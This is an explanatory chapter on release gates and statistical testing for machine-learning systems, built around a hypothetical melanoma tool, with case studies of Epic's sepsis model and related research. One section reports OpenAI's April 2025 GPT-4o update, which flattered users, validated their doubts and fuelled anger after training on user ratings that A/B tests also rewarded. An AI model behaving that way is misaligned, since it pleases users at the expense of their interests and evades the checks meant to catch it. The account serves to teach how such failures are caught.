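Some failures should block a release however rarely they occur. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. A single leak of personal data blocks the release, even if someone has mistakenly set that check to "observe only". Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so *Agentic Behavior Engineering* runs every safety case three to five times and requires every run to pass. The list of blocking failures has to stay short, though, even if that means leaving out some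 serious ones. A missed melanoma can kill, but if a single miss blocked a release, no tool for detecting melanoma would ever be released.

### A complete rule for the skin tool

Suppose version 1 is in use and the company wants to replace it with version 2. It will test both on the same photographs. Before the test, it lists the groups it will check, by skin type, age and camera. It also names three blocking failures:

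- The tool attaches a result to the wrong photograph.
- It reports a photograph it can't read as "not flagged".
- It fails to flag any one of 30 advanced melanomas that every doctor would recognise.

Version 2 may replace version 1 only if it meets every condition in the table. Otherwise version 1 stays.

| Condition | Required for release | Version 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs with a recorded result | all | all | Pass |
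| Sensitivity | at least 90% | 93% | Pass |
| Specificity | at least 80% | 81% | Pass |
| Sensitivity against version 1 | loss of at most 1 point | gain of 1 point | Pass |
| Specificity against version 1 | loss of at most 2 points | gain of 1 point | Pass |
| Sensitivity in each group | at least the clinicians' level | weakest group 57%, clinicians 55% | Pass |
| Sensitivity in each group against version 1 | loss of at most 3 points | weakest group loses 8 points | Fail |
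| Blocking failures | none | none | Pass |

Version 2 fails the gate because of the group from the earlier example, which has a tenth of the melanomas. Sensitivity there drops from 65% to 57%, while for everyone else it rises from 95% to 97%. Blocking the release means missing 1.6 melanomas a week instead of 1.4 and raising ten more false alarms. The rule is still a good one, because without it the update would harm the patients whom the tool already serves worst while benefiting everyone else, and the company can probably reverse the drop by training on more photographs from that group.

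Choosing the margins also involves a value judgement. Losing one point of sensitivity means missing 0.2 more melanomas a week, and losing two points of specificity means 19.6 more false alarms a week. If the company considers these losses equally tolerable, it is treating one missed melanoma as about as bad as 98 false alarms.

An identical copy of version 1 would also score below the specificity floor in about half of all tests by chance, because version 1's true specificity is exactly 80%. The company could increase specificity by raising the decision cut-off slightly, giving up some of its two spare points of sensitivity.

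### From scores to a verdict

The table starts with a check for missing results because a gate can pass a system that it has hardly tested. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate for software that looks for specified conditions in sensor readings. Because one database was not ready when the tests started, neither of the two false-alarm checks ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate counted violations among the checks that had run, found none and passed, and this continued for about two weeks. The repaired gate compares the number of completed checks with the number expected, and treats "unable to determine" as a failure. The skin tool's maker would make the same mistake if its software dropped unreadable photographs and calculated sensitivity from the rest.

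Many gates therefore have more than two possible outcomes. The gate Zeloni and colleagues describe can release a version, block it, send it to a person for review or mark it as impossible to evaluate, and it never releases a version when evidence is missing. Maiorano's gate rejects a version if any score is below 70% of the required level. If a score falls short by less than that, the gate holds the version for the engineers to examine.

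A rule must also specify whether to release a system when the results are unclear. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a new version that was slightly too harmful in one of 32 subgroups. A gate that blocked only when it detected harm released this version in 99.7% of trials. A gate that required evidence that the loss was within the allowed margin in every subgroup released it in 2.6%. The stricter gate needs far more data. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on real images of handwritten digits, it kept the old version every time, even when the new one was better on average.

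The company can test the gate by giving it a version that ought to fail. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed key safety constraints from the prompt in systems that process support tickets, and the gate blocked the result on both sets of tickets. For the skin tool, an engineer could raise the cut-off until sensitivity falls to about 80% and check that the gate stops the release.

Finally, the company records the verdict, the exact candidate, the test set, the rule and the result for each photograph, so that the verdict can be reproduced. Zeloni and colleagues store a snapshot of the test set and thresholds with each run, so an auditor can check an old decision after both have changed.

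### Shadow running, a small share, full release

Suppose the company retrains version 2 on more photographs from the weakest group, and version 2 then passes on a fresh test set with the same overall figures. The next stage is shadow running, in which version 2 processes every new photograph but the clinics see only version 1's answers. The company learns whether the software can handle the clinics' cameras, file formats and workload. It can also compare the number of flags with the roughly 205 a week expected from the test results. If version 2 flags 300 in a week, either the clinics' photographs differ from the test photographs or something is broken.

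Shadow running shows little about sensitivity unless someone establishes the diagnoses. Dermatologists already examine the lesions that version 1 flags. The company should also have a dermatologist examine any lesion that only version 2 flags, partly to score the new version but mainly because the patient may have melanoma.

A shadow test also cannot show how people react to the new version's answers. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study with engineers who run machine learning systems, makes this point about recommender systems, whose users never see the shadow recommendations. Doctors might trust version 2 so much that they stop looking at unflagged lesions themselves, but this can happen only once they see its output.

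The company then releases version 2 to a small share of users, which engineers call a canary release. Some engineers in the interview study worked at companies that start with 1% of traffic. With 5%, version 2 would handle 50 lesions a week, including about one melanoma. If its sensitivity in real use were only 46%, it would miss about one melanoma every two weeks, compared with almost 11 a week after a full release. A canary release limits the harm, but it is a poor way to measure sensitivity, because the company would need months to collect even 20 melanomas. It is better for finding confusing displays, delays and changes in how doctors work.

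Only full release reaches every clinic and enough patients to expose rare failures. A fault that affects one lesion in 10,000 would appear about once in four years at 50 lesions a week, but about every ten weeks at 1,000 a week.

Large companies have automated much of this sequence. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that in 2025 the company used shadow testing in over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning. A new model first receives a small share of traffic, and the platform restores the old one if error rates, response times or processor load exceed a limit. These limits work well for detecting software failures, but they don't measure whether the model's predictions are correct. A skin tool that missed melanomas would stay within all of them if it ran quickly and reliably.

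Comparing versions on live traffic is also harder when the cases are changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have given little formal attention to canary releases under these conditions. The skin tool's maker should at least run both versions during the same weeks, since results from version 2 in summer and version 1 in winter might differ for reasons unrelated to the software.

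None of these stages can replace the offline test, because even a 5% release involves real patients and Article 9(8) requires testing before the system goes on the market.

### Overrides

Someone will eventually want to release a version that has failed the gate. Barking Iguana's *Turning a Golden-Set Score Into a Deployment Gate*, a post on a software blog, recommends planning for this in advance. It would let one named role override the gate for a single release, with a written reason. The version would then go to a smaller share of users than usual, for longer. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which describes a tool that keeps code consistent with its specification, gives each waiver an owner and an expiry date. After that date the waiver itself blocks the gate, so an exception can't become permanent unnoticed.

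At the skin tool's maker, the power to override the gate should belong to the person responsible for patient safety, not to a manager with a sales target. That person could reasonably have overridden the three-point limit for subgroups and released the first version 2, because it found more melanomas overall. But nobody should be able to override the 90% floor while the maker promises a sensitivity of at least 90% in the instructions for use.

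Urgency is the usual argument for an exception to the gate. Sousa and Correia (2026), in *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows*, describe a separate fast lane for urgent fixes, which skips the full set of checks and which teams should use very sparingly. The alternative is to restore an earlier version, which will usually be safer for the skin tool because that version, unlike a hurried repair, has passed its gate.

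A company can check whether its gate blocks releases by counting overrides, the times it released a version that had failed. Barking Iguana suggests that two overrides in a quarter is healthy, while eleven means that the thresholds are wrong or the test no longer matches real use. The count should be compared with the number of failed versions, because if only two versions failed in a quarter and the company released both, the gate didn't block any releases.

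A count of zero can also be misleading if people have found a way around the gate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends following a rejected change through the system to see whether the rejection stops it. The author's approval queue failed this check because scripts could bypass the queue when a component was missing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

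According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well before launch in offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing it with the existing version on measures such as ratings. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems.

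OpenAI's expert testers were less happy with the update. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to weigh these impressions against the update's good results. It launched the update because users in the trial had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

Those reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account adds that the update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so a model that has learned to please users should do well in them whether or not its answers are good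 for those users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, which a small trial before the full release had missed. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to letting behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

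The change to what can block a launch matters most. In April nobody had to override a failed gate, because the rule didn't allow testers' doubts to block the launch. A company can include such judgements in its rule without treating them as measurements. For example, the skin tool's maker could ask ten dermatologists to try each candidate and, if two of them object in writing, delay the release until someone has investigated.

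### Gates that a high score closes

Before releasing its most advanced models, OpenAI also tests whether they could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build such models, set thresholds for these dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches one faces restrictions such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release, whereas an accuracy gate blocks a system that scores too low. A laboratory that underestimates a model's hacking skills may therefore release a dangerous model, while the skin tool's maker holds back a good product if it underestimates sensitivity. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is also harder than showing that a tool is accurate enough, because a model that fails a hacking test might pass it with a better prompt or better tools.

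## How much test data does a gate need?

The skin tool's gate compares measured scores with fixed minimums, but a measured score depends partly on which cases are in the test set. Suppose a version has a true sensitivity of 88%, two points below the declared minimum. On a test set with 100 melanomas, it will still score 90% or more about one time in three, and a gate based only on the score will pass it.

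A gate can allow for luck by requiring a score that exceeds the minimum by a small margin. The margin shrinks as the test set grows, but the clinics see only 20 melanomas a week. The calculations below assume that every diagnosis in the test set is correct.

### The range around a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as an experiment. The cases in it are a random sample from a much larger population, and the score on the sample is an estimate of the score on the population. Miller, who works at Anthropic, wrote for people who test language models, but the reasoning also holds for photographs. The standard error gives the typical size of the estimate's error. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is

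standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the measured share of right answers and *n* is the number of cases. If the tool finds 92 of 100 melanomas, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from 86.7% to 97.3%. If the company repeated the test many times with new photographs, about 95% of these intervals should contain the true sensitivity.

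On small test sets, 95% confidence intervals contain a system's true accuracy less than 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The formula for these intervals also fails when a system gets everything right, because the standard error is then zero. Ten correct answers out of ten would count as proof that the system is always correct.

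Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian calculation or the Wilson interval, which is nearly as easy to compute:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 92 of 100 melanomas found, the Wilson interval runs from 85.0% to 95.9%. The simpler interval starts almost two points higher, so using it would favour the company. A score of 92% on 100 melanomas is therefore consistent with a true detection rate well below the declared 90% or far above it.

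### Proving a minimum

A company that wants to satisfy the stricter reading of the Act's "probabilistic thresholds" can require the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. Only the lower end matters for this purpose, so the company can use a one-sided 95% bound, for which *z* is 1.645. With Wilson's formula, the rule becomes:

release if measured sensitivity ≥ 90% + 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / *n*)

A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would pass about one time in twenty, and a worse tool would pass less often. A measured sensitivity of 92% is enough to pass once the test includes about 610 melanomas, which means 30,500 lesions if the company collects them without selecting by diagnosis. The simpler formula gives 500 melanomas and 25,000 lesions, but those numbers are too low.

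Even with 610 melanomas in the test set, a tool whose true sensitivity is 92% will score below 92%, and so fail the gate, about half the time.

| Melanomas in the test | Unselected lesions needed | Melanomas the tool must find | Chance that a tool with 92% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 95 | 18% |
| 300 | 15,000 | 279 | 30% |
| 610 | 30,500 | 562 | 49% |
| 1,300 | 65,000 | 1,188 | 81% |

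Statisticians call the chance in the last column the power of the test. For a power of 80%, the number of melanomas is:

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) / 0.02)² ≈ 1,300

The clinics would take 65 weeks to supply that many. The 0.02 at the end is the gap between the true sensitivity and the minimum, and it affects the result most. If the company declared a minimum of 88%, the gap would double and about 360 melanomas would be enough. This gives even an honest company a reason to declare a minimum below the sensitivity it believes its tool achieves.

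More data helps only if the tool's true specificity is above the declared 80%. Version 1's is exactly 80%, so it would fail a proof of specificity 19 times out of 20, however many harmless lesions the company photographed. If version 2's true specificity is 81%, it would need about 9,800 harmless lesions to have an 80% chance of passing, which is as many as the clinics see in ten weeks.

A rule this strict will often block good tools. With 100 melanomas, a tool with 92% sensitivity would fail more than four times in five, and patients may then have to rely on clinicians who find 85% of melanomas. If the company accepted 80% confidence instead of 95%, it would need about 580 melanomas, but a tool with exactly 90% sensitivity would pass one time in five. A company short of data would do better to declare a lower minimum. It needs only about 140 melanomas to show that the tool's sensitivity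 is above 85%, the clinicians' level, and it can raise the minimum when it has more data.

### Enriched test sets

In practice, the company would collect photographs of known melanomas from hospital archives and add photographs of harmless lesions, rather than wait for 65,000 lesions. This enriched test set could have 1,300 of each, or 2,600 photographs in all.

Enrichment doesn't by itself distort sensitivity, which the company calculates from melanomas alone, or specificity, which it calculates from harmless lesions alone. It does distort any metric that combines the two groups. In a test set that is half melanomas, 82% of the lesions the tool flags would be melanomas, compared with 8.6% in the clinics, where 2% of lesions are melanomas. The company has to recalculate such metrics using the 2% rate.

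A more serious problem is that archives contain only the melanomas that doctors recognised. Suppose the tool finds 97% of obvious melanomas and 72% of subtle ones. If 20% of the archive's melanomas are subtle, the tool's sensitivity on the archive is 92%. If 40% of the clinics' melanomas are subtle, its sensitivity in the clinics is only 87%. An interval calculated from the archive photographs would not reveal this difference, because it covers only random sampling variation. The archive may also understate the tool's specificity, since a harmless lesion usually gets a laboratory diagnosis only if a doctor found it suspicious. The company should therefore also test the tool on a smaller set of unselected lesions, even though that set would contain few melanomas.

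### When nothing goes wrong

The skin tool's gate also requires a version to flag all 30 advanced melanomas in a test set. A version can pass and still miss some such melanomas in use. If it misses a share *q* of them, the chance that it misses none in *n* cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* cases without a miss, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 30 cases, the bound is about 10%.

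With no failures in 30 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 10%. A tool that misses one obvious melanoma in ten would pass such a test about 4% of the time. It takes 300 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful release in 4,000 simulated trials of one procedure, but they still reported an upper limit of 0.092%. This is slightly higher than 3/4,000 because they used a two-sided interval.

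A short list of blocking cases is still useful because it catches major faults, such as a broken cropping step that makes the tool miss half of all melanomas. But the company shouldn't present zero misses in 30 cases as evidence that the tool rarely misses melanomas.

### Comparing two versions

When the company tests a new version against the one in use, it can run both on the same photographs. Most melanomas are then easy for both versions or hard for both, and these cases add nothing to the difference. Suppose that, on 500 melanomas, version 3 misses 30 that version 2 finds and finds 20 that version 2 misses. The change in sensitivity is

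(20 − 30) / 500 = −2 percentage points

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which describes a release rule for AI agents that process credit cases, gives the variance of such a difference:

variance = (gained + lost) / *n*² − (gained − lost)² / *n*³

For version 3, the standard error is the square root of the variance, or 1.41 points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from −4.8 to +0.8 points. If the company had tested the versions on two separate sets of 500 melanomas and measured 93% and 91%, the interval would have been wider, from −5.4 to +1.4 points.

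The interval includes zero, so version 3 shows no statistically significant loss, but that doesn't show it is good enough. Suppose the company has relaxed its non-inferiority margin for overall sensitivity from one point to three. Version 3 still fails, because the true loss could be as large as 4.8 points. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that a non-inferiority test assumes the candidate is unacceptably worse unless the data rule this out. A rule that blocks a release only when the data show significant harm reverses the burden of proof, so a company can improve its chances of passing by collecting less data. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, the gate that let through a harmful version nearly every time used this kind of rule.

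Proving a narrower margin takes many more melanomas. If two versions are equally good and disagree on 10% of melanomas, as versions 2 and 3 do, a non-inferiority test with a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power needs about 690 melanomas for a three-point margin. For a one-point margin it needs about 6,200, which the clinics would take six years to supply. The original gate's rule, which allowed a measured loss of at most one point, therefore checked the score but came far from proving that the true loss was that small. Updates that change fewer answers can be tested with fewer melanomas. If the versions disagreed on only 2% of melanomas, the one-point margin would take about 1,200.

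The company can also compare two versions with fewer diagnoses. As *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out, a case on which both versions give the same answer does not affect the difference in their accuracy, whatever the correct answer is. The company could run both versions on 10,000 new photographs and ask dermatologists to examine only the lesions that one version flags and the other does not. If there are 400 of these, the other 9,600 need no diagnosis. The company would learn which version finds more melanomas, but not how many both miss, so it would still need a fully diagnosed test set to check the 90% floor.

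### Repeated attempts

A gate with a 5% chance of passing a bad version offers much less protection when a company submits many versions. If it submits ten bad versions, each with an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 slightly harmful candidates, any of which could be released if it passed its own test, and at least one passed in 97.5% of trials.

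The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the attempts. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, the total chance of a false pass stays below 5%, but the skin tool would need about 2,500 melanomas instead of 1,300 for the same power. Choosing the best candidate on separate development data and submitting only that one usually requires fewer test cases. A third option is to fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. A bad version can then pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, so the overall risk stays at 5%.

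Choosing the best of many candidates and then judging it on the same data has a similar effect, because the winner owes part of its score to luck. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured the problem on five collections of datasets, some of them clinical. When a rule accepted any update that raised the validation score, 12.5–25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on data held back for this check. That share was 38–64% for updates that raised the validation score by half a point or less, and at most 4% for those that raised it by more than two points.

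Sunaryono's remedy is to split the data into three parts, choose an update using two of them, test it on the third, and then rotate the parts. An update passes the gate only if the lower bound on its gain exceeds a margin. False improvements fell to at most 1.7% of accepted updates. This method suits a company with few labelled cases, but the gate tests for improvement and would need a different margin to test for non-inferiority.

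Checking the results early is also a form of repeated testing. If the company checks after every 100 melanomas and stops as soon as the tool passes, the tool has several chances to pass by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a test that allows such checks. It works like a series of bets that the new version is better. The company starts with a stake of 1 and considers only the cases where one version is right and the other wrong. With the paper's settings, the stake grows by half when the new version is right and shrinks by half when it is wrong. The company accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the company stops.

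ZayxShawn tried the betting test on small language models that repeatedly revised their own instructions. When no large improvement was available, a rule that kept any change with a higher score on 40 problems accepted 13–21 changes per run, 72–100% of which did not help. The betting test accepted almost no changes. But it limits the error for each candidate, not for a whole run, so a company that tests ten candidates would still have to divide the 5% among them.

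*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses similar bets to decide whether an update is better, worse or within a tolerance. A language model first judges every answer, and people then label selected cases to correct it. A poor judge makes the test slower but doesn't raise the permitted error rate. The common way of choosing cases concentrates on those where the judge is unsure, which can increase the number of labels needed when the judge is very confident. Because the other cases are rarely selected, a single mistake by the judge among them would carry great weight, so the bets have to be cautious. Raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels this method needed. The paper's own method, which also checks cases where a confident judge could be badly wrong, needed fewer labels than the alternatives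 tested.

### Reusing one test set

If the company uses one test set repeatedly, its attempts are no longer independent, because each pass or fail can guide the next version. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a developer who tried to exploit this in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. It tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, each test having a 10% error rate, and learned only whether each change had passed. At least one inferior version passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the area under the ROC curve appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

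Developers keep changes that pass their test and drop those that fail, though they seldom set out to fool it. Feng and colleagues recommend revealing only the verdict and sharing one error budget among all the versions a developer might test. Each test can pass or fail, and each result can lead to a different next version, so ten attempts allow for 1,023 versions. An equal split would leave almost nothing for each. The researchers give more of the budget to the versions more likely to be tested, and when a version passes, its share goes to later tests. In a simulation with 15 attempts and mostly good updates, an equal split led to two approvals on average, while their best method led to 5.5.

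The other remedy is new data. The skin tool's clinics see 20 new melanomas each week, so the company could replace part of its test set with recent cases each year.

Even if each update passes a fair test, a system can gradually get worse, which researchers call bio-creep. The simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) regularly produced bio-creep under policies that did not limit the overall error rate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the usual ways of limiting that rate work only if the data keep the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference version, or setting a limit on the total loss. For the skin tool, the reference could be version 1.

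### Many subgroups

Intervals widen quickly when the company divides its test set into groups. Of 1,300 melanomas, only 130 would come from the group in which version 2 first failed the gate. If version 2 finds 74 of these, or 57%, the interval runs from 48% to 65%. The company then can't tell whether version 2 is better or worse than the clinicians, who find 55%. In a group with ten melanomas, the tool could find all ten and still have a true sensitivity of 74%.

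If every group must pass a non-inferiority test, the company doesn't have to divide the 5% among them. In a harmful version, the loss is too large in at least one group. The version can be released only if it passes that group's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a good version with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups would pass in all ten only 11% of the time, if the results are independent. To reduce this problem, the company can choose a few groups before the test, based on where harm is likely, and collect extra melanomas from them. With a three-point margin and 10% disagreement, each group would need about 690 melanomas.

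If the company wants to name the groups in which the new version is better, it does have to correct for the number of groups, because each group it names is a separate claim. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) does this for two language models compared on ten types of question, and limits the chance of making any false claim. Using such a correction to search for harm would be a mistake, because it makes harm harder to establish in any one group, and a gate that blocks only established harm would then release more bad versions.

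### Related cases

The formulas so far treat each case as independent, but a patient may have several lesions, and a clinic may photograph one lesion several times. If the tool gives the same answer for every photograph of a lesion, 500 photographs of 100 melanomas provide no more information than one photograph of each.

Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which accounts for how strongly errors are correlated within each group of related cases. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error, so the test would need nine times as many questions to be as precise as the ordinary formula implies. In another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The skin tool's maker should report the number of patients and clinics as well as photographs. If the test set comes from only a few clinics, even the clustered formula can give intervals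 that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals in small tests of this kind.

### Systems that vary from run to run

The answers of a system built on a language model vary from run to run, so the uncertainty in its score comes from both the choice of questions and the variation in answers. The company can reduce the uncertainty from varying answers by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times reduces the variance by half. In this example, even unlimited repetition would reduce the variance by at most two thirds, because the uncertainty from the choice of questions would remain.

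Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, just to get steadier scores. The company would then be testing a system that behaves differently from the one it plans to release. The company also should not count five answers to each of 100 questions as 500 independent cases, because answers to the same question are related, like five photographs of one lesion.

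How much it helps to repeat the same questions depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions of a similar kind. With enough repetition, a company can measure benchmark accuracy almost perfectly and still know little about generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*.

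Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and recommend a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. The statistical model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the questions. An accuracy declaration under Article 13 concerns generalized accuracy, because a clinic wants to know how well the tool will work on its own patients. To estimate that, testing the tool on a new patient's photograph is usually more useful than running it again on a photograph already tested.

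## Does the test score describe the system in use?

Even a test with thousands of melanomas can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. The score can mislead if the clinics' patients differ from the test patients, if whoever scores the answers makes mistakes, if the system has already seen the answers, or if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Any of these problems can be present on the day of release, before anything in the clinics has changed.

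### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and it is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that predicts it. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes, and the hospital can alert staff when the score passes a cut-off. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

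*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan, reports an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, a test on patients other than those the developer used. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The stays fell between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Epic had reported substantially better results. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of about 33%, and often raised false alarms.

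Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis but not the hour it began, so a test that relies on such codes can count a warning as correct even if doctors had already started treatment.

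The model's inputs included antibiotics, which may have made this worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the order helps the model predict sepsis without giving the doctor any new information.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model, so no single figure could have predicted how well it would perform at a given hospital. Across several external validations, the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

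### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 and reported areas under the curve between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Each hospital system can tune this version on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model before using it. They set the cut-off at each site so the model would find 60% of sepsis cases, and compared the other figures.

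| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that cut-off | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the results supported the vendor's figures. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had areas under the curve between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second version scored higher at every site. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

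But the ranking of patients carried over between hospitals much better than the cut-off did. Michigan had to lower the cut-off to 14 to reach 60% sensitivity, so Emory's cut-off of 37 would have left it below 60%. Average specificity across the four sites is 90%, so a hospital that planned for the average would expect ten false alarms per 100 patients without sepsis, but Michigan had 17.

The last row of the table changes what "60% sensitivity" means. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because these scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model found 60% of the other 69.9%, or about 42% of all cases. Leaving these patients out is reasonable when judging how well the scores work,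 but a hospital manager who wants to know what share of sepsis patients the software will catch needs the 42% figure.

### What counts as one case

The sepsis figures also depend on whether one counts patients or scores. When one counts patients, the model is right if any score passes the cut-off before sepsis begins, and 25% of flagged patients at Emory had sepsis. If one counts scores instead, each high score is right only if sepsis follows within a set time. With a four-hour limit, one in 24 high scores was right at Emory and one in 69 at Michigan. The count by score is closer to what a nurse who responds to every alert experiences, although hospitals can reduce the burden by silencing repeat alerts for several hours.

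The skin tool has the same problem, because its specificity of 80% is per lesion. If a patient has five harmless lesions and the tool's errors on them are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about two in three such patients would get at least one false alarm. Errors on one person's skin are probably related, which would lower that share, but the company should also measure specificity per patient and report it in the instructions next to the per-lesion figure.

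### Testing on the right patients

Wong and colleagues conclude that each hospital should validate the model locally. This is sound advice for a large hospital like Michigan's, which had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. But a clinic that sees one melanoma a week would need about two years to collect 100 cases. For rare conditions, the model's provider has to validate it across many clinics.

The company can keep all the photographs from several clinics out of training, test the tool on them and report the result for each clinic as well as the average. This is a harder test than holding back random photographs, because random photographs come from the same cameras and doctors as the training set. Suppose doctors in one hospital put a ruler next to lesions that worry them. A model can learn that rulers go with melanoma and score well on new photographs from that hospital. The fault would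 show up only at a clinic that doesn't use rulers.

If the company knows how its test patients differ from the clinics' patients, it can also reweight the results. In the earlier example, subtle melanomas were twice as common in the clinics as in the archive, so the company could give each subtle one in the archive more weight and predict the clinics' 87% from archive photographs alone. With 1,300 melanomas, the standard error would rise from about 0.8 points to 1.2, because the result would depend more on the 260 subtle ones. Reweighting can't correct for anything missing from the archive, such as a new type of camera.

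### When the grader makes mistakes

A laboratory can usually tell the company whether a lesion was melanoma. Free-text answers are harder to score, and developers often use a language model to grade them. Suppose the skin tool's maker adds an assistant that answers doctors' questions, and the release gate requires at least 90% of its answers to be right. A language model grades 1,000 answers and accepts 910, so the assistant appears to pass with 91%.

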